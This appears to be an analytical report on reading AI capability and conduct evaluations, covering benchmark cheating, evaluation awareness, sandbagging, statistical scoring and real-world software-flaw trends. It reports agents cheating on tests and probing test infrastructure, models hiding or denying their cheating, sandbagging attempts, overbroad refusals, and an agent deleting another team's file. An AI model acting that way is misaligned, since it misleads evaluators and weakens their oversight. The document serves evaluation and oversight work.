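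By contrast, Kouremetis and colleagues put the rate in CAISI's earlier review at about 0.3% of transcripts. Their own study tested newer models and used a broader definition of cheating, which included failed attempts and searches of the agent's own sandbox for the answer. The models also had ready-made search tools and no rule against using them. Whether looking up a solution is cheating when nobody has forbidden it is debatable, but this hardly matters for judging hacking skill, because a copied answer doesn't demonstrate any.

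The same models then tried the tasks again with rules against cheating. A plain instruction to solve the task legitimately reduced the share of runs with attempted cheating from 33.0% to 18.6%. A sterner prompt, which listed the banned actions and threatened automatic failure, reduced it to 8.5%. Eight models still passed at least one task by cheating, and attempts shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. Such prompts take little effort and are worth using, but evaluators also have to block the shortcuts.

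With the rules in place, the models solved more tasks cleanly, about 36% with the plain instruction and 34% with the sterner one. So the raw score of 41.5% was too high, and the clean score of 26.1% was too low. A model that looks up an answer may have been able to work it out, and treating the run as a failure hides that ability. Claude Opus 4.8 is the clearest case:

| Result out of 23 tasks | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
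|---|---|---|
| Passed, no rules | 19 | 19 |
| Solved cleanly, no rules | 8 | 15 |
| Solved cleanly, plain instruction | 20 | 17 |

Discarding the cheated runs would have made Opus 4.8 look much weaker than GPT-5.5, even though it could do at least as well without cheating. Each model had only one attempt at each task per prompt, so a difference of three tasks could be luck, but a rise from 8 to 20 almost certainly isn't. Evaluators who find cheating should therefore close the shortcut and run the task again instead of discarding the run.

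CAISI now runs its coding tests offline but lets agents in its hacking tests install software and visit approved sites. It also rewrote rules that had been too loose or too strict. On CVE-Bench, for example, agents may now read the target's source code, as a human researcher would, but may not look up an existing exploit. An attempt fails if the agent brings down the server by any means other than the described flaw.

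### Catching it

People cannot read every transcript from a large test, so evaluators use language models to flag suspicious ones. CAISI got better results when it gave these reviewers the intended solution and examples of what to flag and what to ignore. It started with reviewers that flagged too much, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but will never see a case the reviewer missed. It also combines the verdicts of several reviewers to even out their errors.

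Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning either. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. UK AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and to the best of its knowledge, none of its published scores includes a successful cheat.

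All five models in that analysis tried to cheat, and the more capable ones did not consistently cheat more often. UK AISI thinks a developer's training methods matter more than capability in how often a model cheats. It warns that a more capable model's cheating may still be harder to detect, even if it is no more frequent. Cheating can also become so common that the evaluator struggles to get a usable score. Forkast reports that METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated before, and UK AISI says this significantly affected METR's results.

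Tests with several agents need more care, because cheating spreads between them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too. When they saw that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem with no record of other agents' work, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. Evaluators should therefore delete a cheat from any shared record instead of marking it as rejected, and restart the agents that saw it.

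### Cheating rates as a result in themselves

Cheating spoils a capability score, but it is also a kind of conduct that evaluators can measure. In December 2026 Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* published rates for 20 models on ordinary tasks. In one, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon come from the tracker, and the others from Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*:

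| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The test is small, so the order of the best few models could easily change in a repeat. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between 4% and 50% is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private and pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to developers.

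A buyer can use these rates to decide how closely to supervise an agent. They are less useful for judging whether cheating inflated a hacking score, because a model that behaves well on routine work may act differently when stuck on a very hard task. To judge that, a reader needs to know what the transcripts of the hacking test showed.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a problem mainly for tests of conduct. Recognising a capability test doesn't give a model skills it lacks, and if the model then tries its hardest, evaluators can measure what it is able to do. Tests of conduct are meant to show how a model behaves when it believes the situation is real, and evaluators can't learn this from a model that behaves well because it has recognised the test.

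Evaluators can badly underestimate misconduct if a model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it believes are real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises the test half the time, evaluators will see misconduct in 1% of runs, which is too low but still a warning. If it recognises the test 95% of the time, they will see misconduct in 0.1% of runs, or one in 1,000, and may well miss it.

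The sabotage study by Souly and colleagues is one of the more careful attempts to measure models' awareness of being tested. It tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5, all from 2025. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company, on tasks that it could secretly do badly. Another language model played the user and made up the results of the tested model's tool calls.

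The simplest measure is how often a model mentions that it might be in a test. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. For the early version of Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. Models often raised the possibility and then carried on as if the situation were real, so a mention doesn't prove that a model believed it was being tested.

Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, but did slightly better when Souly and colleagues asked the models directly to tell tests from real use. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the institute could not read its full reasoning, so its rate of zero is very weak evidence that it failed to recognise tests. Readers have reason to doubt any evaluation report that treats few mentions as evidence of low awareness.

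To find out what gave the test away, UK AISI collected records of its own staff using Claude Code for real work, then ran similar tasks in its simulated environment. When the tasks were alike, even the best model could tell the simulation from real use only 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The models distinguished the sabotage scenarios from real use much more reliably, often because the stakes seemed unusually high, so the tasks gave the test away more than the environment did.

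Better simulation can't fully solve this, because current models rarely meet the situations that matter most in real use. Souly and colleagues point out that if a model did meet such a task in real work, it might be just as suspicious that it was being tested, so the test would still be a fair guide to its conduct. But this holds only while the test and the real work contain the same kinds of task.

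The way evaluators run a test can also hide a model's awareness that it is being tested. In this study, the model that ran the scenario could go back and try a different approach if the tested model became suspicious or refused. Reporting only the last version of the conversation would leave out many of the versions in which the tested model became suspicious, so UK AISI also counted awareness across all versions.

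Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage, which is some evidence in the models' favour. But Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused the research tasks, and a refusal can end a scenario before the model can sabotage anything. Sonnet 4.5 even declined to help format the study's scenario descriptions. The researchers acknowledge that a model could also have passed if it sabotaged work only when it was confident of not being caught.

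Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that believes a scenario is fictional may do things it would not do to real people, and UK AISI could not rule out this explanation for Mythos 5's attack on an open-source project. In most tests of behaviour, though, the greater worry is that a model will recognise the test and look safer than it is.

### Deliberate underperformance

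The exception to the rule about capability tests is a model that recognises the test and does badly on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. A model might do this because someone instructed or trained it to, or because it inferred that a high score would lead to restrictions. Sandbagging makes the model look less capable than it is, and it would be most damaging in a test used to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

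Models can hold back on tests, or "sandbag", when told to. It is less clear whether they do so unasked, and how well. Forkast describes a test of GPT-5.6 Sol by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI models. The model tried to work out what the evaluators wanted to measure and adjust its behaviour to match. In about 70% of the samples where it did this, it was completely wrong about the purpose, so its strategy didn't work. This suggests that the model is not skilled at sandbagging, but its tendency to try is still a concern, and a later model may guess better.

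No current method detects sandbagging reliably. The clearest sign would be a score below chance, though only crude underperformance would produce one. If a model gets only ten of 100 four-option questions right, when guessing would give about 25, the probability of doing so badly by luck is roughly one in 7,000. Either the model must have known many of the answers or the answer key is wrong.

Evaluators can also check whether a model fails easy tasks while solving harder ones of the same kind. Or they can train it briefly on the task, since a large jump in its score after very little training suggests that the ability was already there. But UK AISI often can't train the models it tests. Reading the model's reasoning may help, but the results on cheating show that models don't always write down what they are doing.

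Many surprisingly low scores have ordinary causes, such as refusals, broken tools, small budgets and faulty tests. Evaluators should rule these out before suspecting sandbagging, because they are easier to find and fix. If the score stays low, evaluators should conclude only that they did not find the ability, and decision-makers should allow for the possibility that the model has it.

### A checklist for reading an evaluation report

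Readers should first check for faults that overstate danger if they plan to restrict a model because of a high score, and for faults that understate it if they plan to release a model because of a low score.

| Fault | What to look for | Effect on apparent danger |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions in the training data | Similar results on a private or newly written test | Overstates |
| Known attacks in the training data (security tests) | A search for new attacks on this model | Understates |
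| Cheated runs counted as successes | A transcript review, with clean solves reported separately | Overstates |
| Cheated runs counted as failures | New runs with the shortcut closed | Understates |
| Impossible tasks, or tests that reject correct answers | Proof that someone has solved each task and passed its tests | Understates |
| Tests that accept poor answers | Expert review of a sample of passing answers | Overstates |
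| Errors by a grading model | Human checks of both flagged and unflagged answers | Either |
| Refusals or broken tools in capability tests | The number of runs affected and what the evaluators did about them | Understates |
| Evaluation awareness in tests of conduct | A comparison with real use, and access to the model's reasoning | Usually understates |
| Deliberate underperformance | Consistent results across related tasks, and further training where possible | Understates |

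## Turning raw scores into comparisons, with their uncertainty

A score that has passed these checks is still an estimate. A model that solves 70% of one set of hacking challenges might solve 64% or 76% of another, equally hard set. Evaluators need to know how large this error is before they rank two models or compare a score with a threshold.

### The questions asked and others like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST report AI 800-3) distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions the test could have included. The average score is a reasonable estimate of both, but its error is larger for generalized accuracy.

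Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because a model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Generalized accuracy is also uncertain because another set of questions might have suited the model better or worse. If evaluators ask n questions k times each, the variance of their estimate of generalized accuracy is

B/n + W/(nk)

where B measures how much the model's success rate differs between questions and W how much its results vary between attempts at the same question. For benchmark accuracy, the first term disappears.

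Suppose a model always gets the same 70 of 100 questions right and the other 30 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%. The standard error of its generalized accuracy is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 79%. (95% of intervals calculated this way should contain the true value.) Asking the same 100 questions again would not narrow the interval, but asking new ones would.

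Most people who read a hacking score want to know about generalized accuracy, because real targets are not in the test. CAISI's published standard errors seem to be for generalized accuracy. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, CAISI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 70.5% with a standard error of 2.7 points, which is what the simple formula gives. Mythos Preview scored 65.6%. If the two errors are independent, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −3 to 13 points, so the models may be equally good at such challenges. But both models attempted the same challenges, so comparing them challenge by challenge could give a more precise answer.

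Keller and colleagues also fitted statistical models that estimate how difficult each question is, using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. This narrows the intervals but requires more assumptions. It also separates variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. Results differed more from question to question on "Penguins in a Table", and more between attempts at the same question on "Formal Fallacies". Evaluators with money for more runs would therefore learn more by adding questions to a test like "Penguins in a Table", and by repeating questions on one like "Formal Fallacies".

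### One scale for many tests

Percentages from different benchmarks are hard to combine, because 60% on a hard test may be more impressive than 90% on an easy one. Item response theory deals with this by estimating the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. Researchers developed it for human exams. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the exam questions, and uses the simplest version, the one-parameter model:

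p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, so it can compare models even if they did not all take the same tests.

CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. A gap of d points therefore multiplies the odds by 10^(d/400). In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) put GPT-5.5 at 1260 and V4 Pro at 800. The gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by 10^1.15, or about 14:

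| V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

Each ability score has a 95% margin of error of 28 points. If these errors are independent, the gap between two scores has a margin of about 40 points. With that margin, the estimated gap corresponds to odds between 11 and 18 times as high.

The raw scores show a much smaller gap. On PortBench, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro 44%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were only about 4.5 times as high. Both figures can be right, because the factor of 14 applies to a single task of a given difficulty. A benchmark also contains tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that neither can solve, and these bring the average scores closer together.

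### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4

CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five domains:

| Domain and benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking: CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| Software: SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software: PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science: FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
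| Science: GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning: ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
| Mathematics: OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics: PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics: SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Overall ability | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI concluded that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months older. But DeepSeek itself put the model three to six months behind the leading ones in its technical report, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*.

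V4 Pro did better on cost. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found that was neither significantly worse on public benchmarks nor significantly more expensive per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. In 2025 NIST had reported that DeepSeek's earlier models trailed American ones on both cost and performance.

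CAISI compared the cost of running each model on tasks that both had solved, because token prices alone didn't show which model was cheaper to use. DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input, but 23% less for output and about a fifth as much for input it had already processed. Comparing only tasks that both solved is fair to both models but leaves out the cost of failed attempts. For a buyer with harder tasks, cost per success is a better measure.

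### What the critics dispute

In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026), who write about open models, attribute the large gap in ability to V4 Pro's poor results on three benchmarks. They have a specific complaint about each:

- **CTF-Archive-Diamond.** CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the challenges and used item response theory to estimate the full score.
- **PortBench.** CAISI keeps this test private, so outsiders cannot check it.
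- **ARC-AGI-2.** CAISI averaged the scores across tasks, which differs from the official scoring method.

The complaint about the hacking score is reasonable, because such an estimate assumes that the model would do about as well on the missing challenges as its ability and their difficulty suggest, and CAISI does not report how many challenges it ran or how large the error is. Keeping PortBench private also protects it from contamination. The scoring of ARC-AGI-2 matters least, because CAISI scored every model the same way.

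CAISI responds to the charge of selective testing by saying that it committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance and did not pick them by their results. This is a good defence, but it does not show that the benchmarks or their weights were the right ones. CAISI weights each domain equally, and each benchmark equally within its domain, so among these nine benchmarks ARC-AGI-2 counts as much as the three mathematics tests together.

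In a rough calculation from the raw percentages, Opus 4.6 averages about 8 points more than V4 Pro when each domain has equal weight, but only about 5 points more when each benchmark does. V4 Pro is slightly ahead on science and mathematics alone, so someone who wants a model for scientific work could reasonably conclude that it was no more than two months behind. CAISI's estimate is more relevant to someone worried about hacking.

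The published margin of error does not include the effect of the choice of benchmarks. Replacing CAISI's benchmarks with DeepSeek's changed the estimated lag by six months, while the published margin of 28 points is equivalent to only about two weeks. This conversion assumes that V4 Pro matched GPT-5, in which case American models had gained about 460 points in eight months.

Other estimates mostly fall in between, although they do not all compare the same models. Several use the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes its method, which also puts models and benchmarks on a single scale but uses whole benchmark scores instead of separate tasks.

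| Source of the estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, with its own benchmarks | V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| CAISI, with DeepSeek's benchmarks | V4 Pro and American models | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek, according to ChinaTalk | V4 and the leading models | 3–6 months |
| Brand and Lambert, with Epoch AI's index | Open and closed models since DeepSeek's R1 | 3–7 months |
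| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |

Brand and Lambert also object that both CAISI and Epoch AI rely on simple scaffolds instead of the coding tools that models learn to use in training. Better tools would probably raise the scores, but they might help closed models as much as open ones, so the effect on the gap between them is unclear. Brand thinks open models are close to closed ones in real performance, while Lambert thinks closed models are further ahead.

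### When one ability is not enough

A month earlier, Lambert (2026) had made a more basic objection in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, which was that treating the gap as a single distance hides which abilities differ. V4 Pro, for example, matched GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test but solved less than half as many hacking challenges.

CAISI partly dealt with this in July, when it fitted a separate scale for hacking in its assessment of GLM-5.2. The model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. The July assessment also left out abstract reasoning and added ExploitBench, so the difference between V4 Pro's eight-month lag and GLM-5.2's six-month lag may partly reflect the change in tests.

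The one-parameter model also assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. A two-parameter model drops this assumption by multiplying θ − δ by a number for each task, called its discrimination. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted two-parameter models to the results of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the one-parameter model on all eight.

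A single "safety" ability explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three abilities, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and one overall score would hide this drawback for ordinary users. These results are about safety benchmarks and do not show that CAISI's capability scale fits badly. A single scale is more defensible for capability because capability scores tend to rise and fall together.

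More complicated statistical models also need more data. A human exam may have thousands of test-takers, while CAISI fitted its scale for the V4 evaluation to 35 AI models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from the human data for which the standard methods were designed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran into this problem when they split their language models into two halves and picked the 25 tasks with the highest discrimination in the first half. On one benchmark, those tasks kept only 28% of that discrimination in the second half. Adding assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 68%. CAISI chose the one-parameter model because it is simple and predicts well, which is sensible with so few AI models. However, its scores work better as a summary of the separate results than as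 a replacement for them.

Item response theory can also help detect sandbagging, because it gives the probability of a suspicious pattern such as failing easy tasks while passing hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be unusually cautious on selected safety questions, and their test detected at least 80% of these cases while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary models. A model that held back evenly on every question would look weaker overall, so to detect this, evaluators need an earlier estimate of its ability.

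### One success in ten, and none in 41

Agent tests often have far fewer attempts than question sets have questions, and the usual margin-of-error formula is unreliable for such small samples. For example, Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. The formula gives a success rate of 10% plus or minus 19 points, a range that includes impossible values below zero.

An exact interval contains the true success rates that could plausibly have produced the result, here one success in ten attempts. If the true rate were 0.25%, ten attempts would produce at least one success only about 2.5% of the time. If it were 44.5%, they would produce no more than one success about 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval therefore runs from 0.25% to 44.5%, so the result proves that the model can complete the attack but gives very little information about how often it would succeed.

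When nothing succeeds, evaluators usually want only an upper bound. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the one-sided 95% bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Kimi K3 failed to take full control through any of ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws, which puts the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate at about 7%. A two-sided 95% interval ends at about 9% because it leaves only 2.5% on the upper side. When there are no successes in n attempts, the one-sided bound is approximately 3/n, so showing that a rate is below 1% takes about 300 failures without a success.

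The 7% bound applies only to tasks like those in the test. All 41 flaws are in the same browser engine, so the result gives no bound for a poorly protected router or an old office server. Even for browser flaws, the bound may be too low because the formula treats the 41 results as independent. A model that lacks one essential technique could fail at all of them for the same reason, then succeed at many once someone supplies that technique.

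### Borrowing evidence from related tests

Evaluators can get more out of small samples by analysing related tests together. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, UK AISI, 2025) presents a software package for this. The package fits hierarchical models, which group attempts by task and tasks by field, and can work with fewer than 20 results per evaluation.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of its attempts across a group of cyber ranges but fails all five attempts on one of them. A hierarchical model would estimate its success rate on that range at somewhere between 0% and 40%. Five attempts are too few to justify an estimate of 0%, but using the group's 40% would ignore the failures. The more the success rates differ between ranges, the closer the model's estimate is to 0%.

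As an invented example, suppose the group's results count as much as ten attempts on this range. The estimate is then (0 + 0.4 × 10) / (5 + 10), or about 27%. After 50 failures in 50 attempts, the estimate would fall to 4/60, or about 7%, because the range's own results would outweigh the group's.

This adjustment towards the group can hide an unusual strength. If the agent had succeeded in all five attempts, the same calculation would give 60%. That is a sensible estimate if the range is typical of the group, but too low if the agent is unusually good at that kind of attack. Evaluators should therefore publish the raw counts beside the adjusted estimates, especially for the most dangerous tasks.

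Luettgau and colleagues also argue that a single number is a poor guide near a threshold. If the threshold is 25%, few people would consider a model at 24.9% harmless and one at 25.1% dangerous. Evaluators can instead report the probability that the true rate is above the threshold. For 12 successes in 40 attempts, this probability is about 80% if every rate was considered equally likely beforehand. Officials can decide in advance how much risk of a wrong answer they will accept.

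### What an average hides

Two agents with the same average score can be very different to work with. Suppose each succeeds in 80% of its runs, but the first always completes the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, while the second has an 80% chance of success on every run of every task. If each task is run five times, the first agent will succeed all five times on 80% of tasks, and the second on only about 33% (0.8⁵). Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that people who deploy the first agent can find its weak spots and work around them, but people who deploy the second can't.

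Pass^k, the chance that k attempts at a task all succeed, measures this kind of reliability. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) reports it alongside pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, for an agent that used GPT-5 to operate a computer. The agent succeeded at least once in ten runs on about 78% of tasks, but in all ten on only about 36%. The second figure is more relevant to a company that wants to leave the agent unsupervised.

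Some of this unreliability comes from how the tasks are worded. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to make the goal explicit, the share of tasks that the agent completed in all three attempts rose from 45% to 58%. An agent can interpret a vague instruction in a reasonable way that the grader does not accept, so a low pass^k may also indicate a poorly written test.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that models became considerably more accurate between early 2024 and mid-2026, but only a little more reliable. The study ran 15 models from that period five times on each task in two benchmarks, one for general assistants and one for customer service. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways. Many agents also still failed when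 an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, so other agents may do better.

An average also treats all failures as equally bad. Rabanser and colleagues left safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still get a high average. In a capability test, an average can hide a dangerous success. A model that fails 199 of 200 exploit tasks scores 0.5%, but its one success could be a working attack on software that millions of people use. Evaluators should list such successes separately and rerun those tasks, because an attacker would also try them again.

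## Comparing test results with what happens in the world

Evaluators can measure a model's hacking ability precisely and still not know how much harm it will do. Harm happens only if someone wants to attack, gets access to the model, carries out the steps it can't help with, and gets past the target's defenders.

### From ability to harm

A rough estimate of the yearly harm from one kind of attack is

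harm = N × a × s × d × L

where N is the number of people who would try it, a is the share of them who can get and afford a capable model, s is the chance that someone with the model completes the attack on an undefended target, d is the chance that defenders fail to stop it, and L is the average loss.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 criminals want to carry out an attack and 20% of them can get a capable model. Of those, 30% could complete the attack (s), defenders fail to stop 10% of these attacks (d), and each success costs the victim $200,000. That makes six successful attacks and $1.2 million in losses. A new model that raises s to 60% would double the harm. If instead an open-weight model no better than the old one became available to all 1,000 criminals, the harm would be five times the original. If companies then patched their software faster and d fell from 10% to 2%,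 the harm would return to its original level. An evaluator who measured only s would detect only the first of these three changes.

| Factor | What tests can measure | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Motive (N) | Nothing | How many people attempt such attacks |
| Access and cost (a) | How well safeguards hold, and the price of a run | Stolen accounts and the spread of open-weight models |
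| Ability with the model (s) | Results from benchmarks, cyber ranges and uplift studies | Steps outside the test, such as turning stolen data into money |
| Defence (d) | Results from the few ranges with active defenders | How quickly organisations patch and how often they catch intruders |
| Severity (L) | Very little | Losses in past attacks, and whether victims have backups |

The formula is more useful for finding gaps in the evidence than for forecasting, because the factors affect one another. A stronger model may attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and a frightening test result may lead defenders to prepare.

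### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compares test results with evidence from real software. It combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. On that index, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). Most of these benchmarks measure exploitation, or turning a known flaw into a working attack.

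An attacker also has to find a flaw, and no benchmark for finding flaws was hard enough to distinguish between the best models. Epoch AI therefore counted the serious flaws published by 21 organisations. The total was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just after selected companies got access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software.

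The results may not be due entirely to the model, because Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits and the companies were searching much harder. Running an older model on the same code with the same budget would show how much the new model contributed. The closest thing to such a test comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, which other AI tools had already searched. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than the earlier tools. But curl is one of the most heavily checked programs, so the model could still find far more in software that has been checked less.

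Epoch AI concludes that the jump in exploitation was real, but that it is unclear whether there was a jump in discovery. It thinks the practical gain in discovery came mostly from fewer false alarms and better judgement of how serious a flaw is. That judgement is still far from perfect. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical severity, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same findings.

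### Twice as many flaws on record

If AI makes software flaws easier to find and exploit, public records should show more flaws being found and exploited. The main record is the CVE list, a public catalogue of software flaws. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November, compared with another tracker's count of 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. Halfway through 2026, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported a forecast of roughly 66,000 for the year.

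Known attacks have grown more slowly. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives VulnCheck's figures for the first half of the year. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports a comparison by Cisco's security researchers. *Google* (Greig, 2026) gives counts from Google's threat researchers.

| Source of the figures | Recorded flaws | Flaws known to have been exploited |
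|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 against the previous six months | Up 45% | Up 10%, to 495 |
| Cisco, October 2026 against a year earlier | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| Google, January to August 2026 | Monthly total doubled | 141, against 127 in all of 2025 |

According to VulnCheck, 1.4% of recorded flaws were exploited in the first half of 2026, down from 1.9% a year earlier, and the share was still near 1.4% in November. Even if the share stays the same, the danger can grow as more flaws are recorded. At 1.4%, an increase from 35,000 recorded flaws to 100,000 would raise the number exploited from about 490 to 1,400.

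The share is also a poor estimate of the chance that attackers will exploit a given new flaw. VulnCheck divides the flaws newly found to be exploited in a period by all the flaws published in that period, so the two groups only partly overlap. Attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication, and the newest flaws have had little time to be exploited. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, does not divide one count by the other, partly because more organisations can now add flaws to the CVE list, which makes the list longer without making software less secure.

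Lists of exploited flaws are incomplete too. In November VulnCheck set up vulnerable copies of OpenEMR, a medical records system, as bait. Attackers began exploiting five flaws within 24 hours of their publication (Baines, 2026, *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*). VulnCheck saw attacks on eight OpenEMR flaws in all, none of which were on the US government's list of exploited flaws.

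Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws. This is fair evidence that publishing AI-found flaws has not caused a wave of attacks, but weak evidence about what attackers can do with AI, because the sample would not include flaws that attackers found and kept secret.

Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation mainly to quick attacks on flaws that developers have already patched, rather than to attacks on previously unknown ones. A high score on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws, may therefore be a better guide to current attacks than a score for finding new flaws. But Google's analyst said only that it was "possible" that attackers find it easier to use AI to attack patched flaws.

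The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Attackers may have become faster, but the surge would also explain the drop, because it gave them far more newly published flaws to choose from.

### Flaws found, reported and fixed

Defenders benefit from a discovery only after someone has checked it, reported it and fixed it. Anthropic (2026) publishes totals for each stage of its search of open-source software. On 2 November they were:

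| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower number of fixes, 217. VulnCheck counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, which does not match Anthropic's own total. The share fixed is 0.6% (217 of 37,966) or 12% (629 of 5,087), depending on the figures used. The second is a fairer measure of how maintainers have responded, because they can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Neither share measures how many users have installed the patches.

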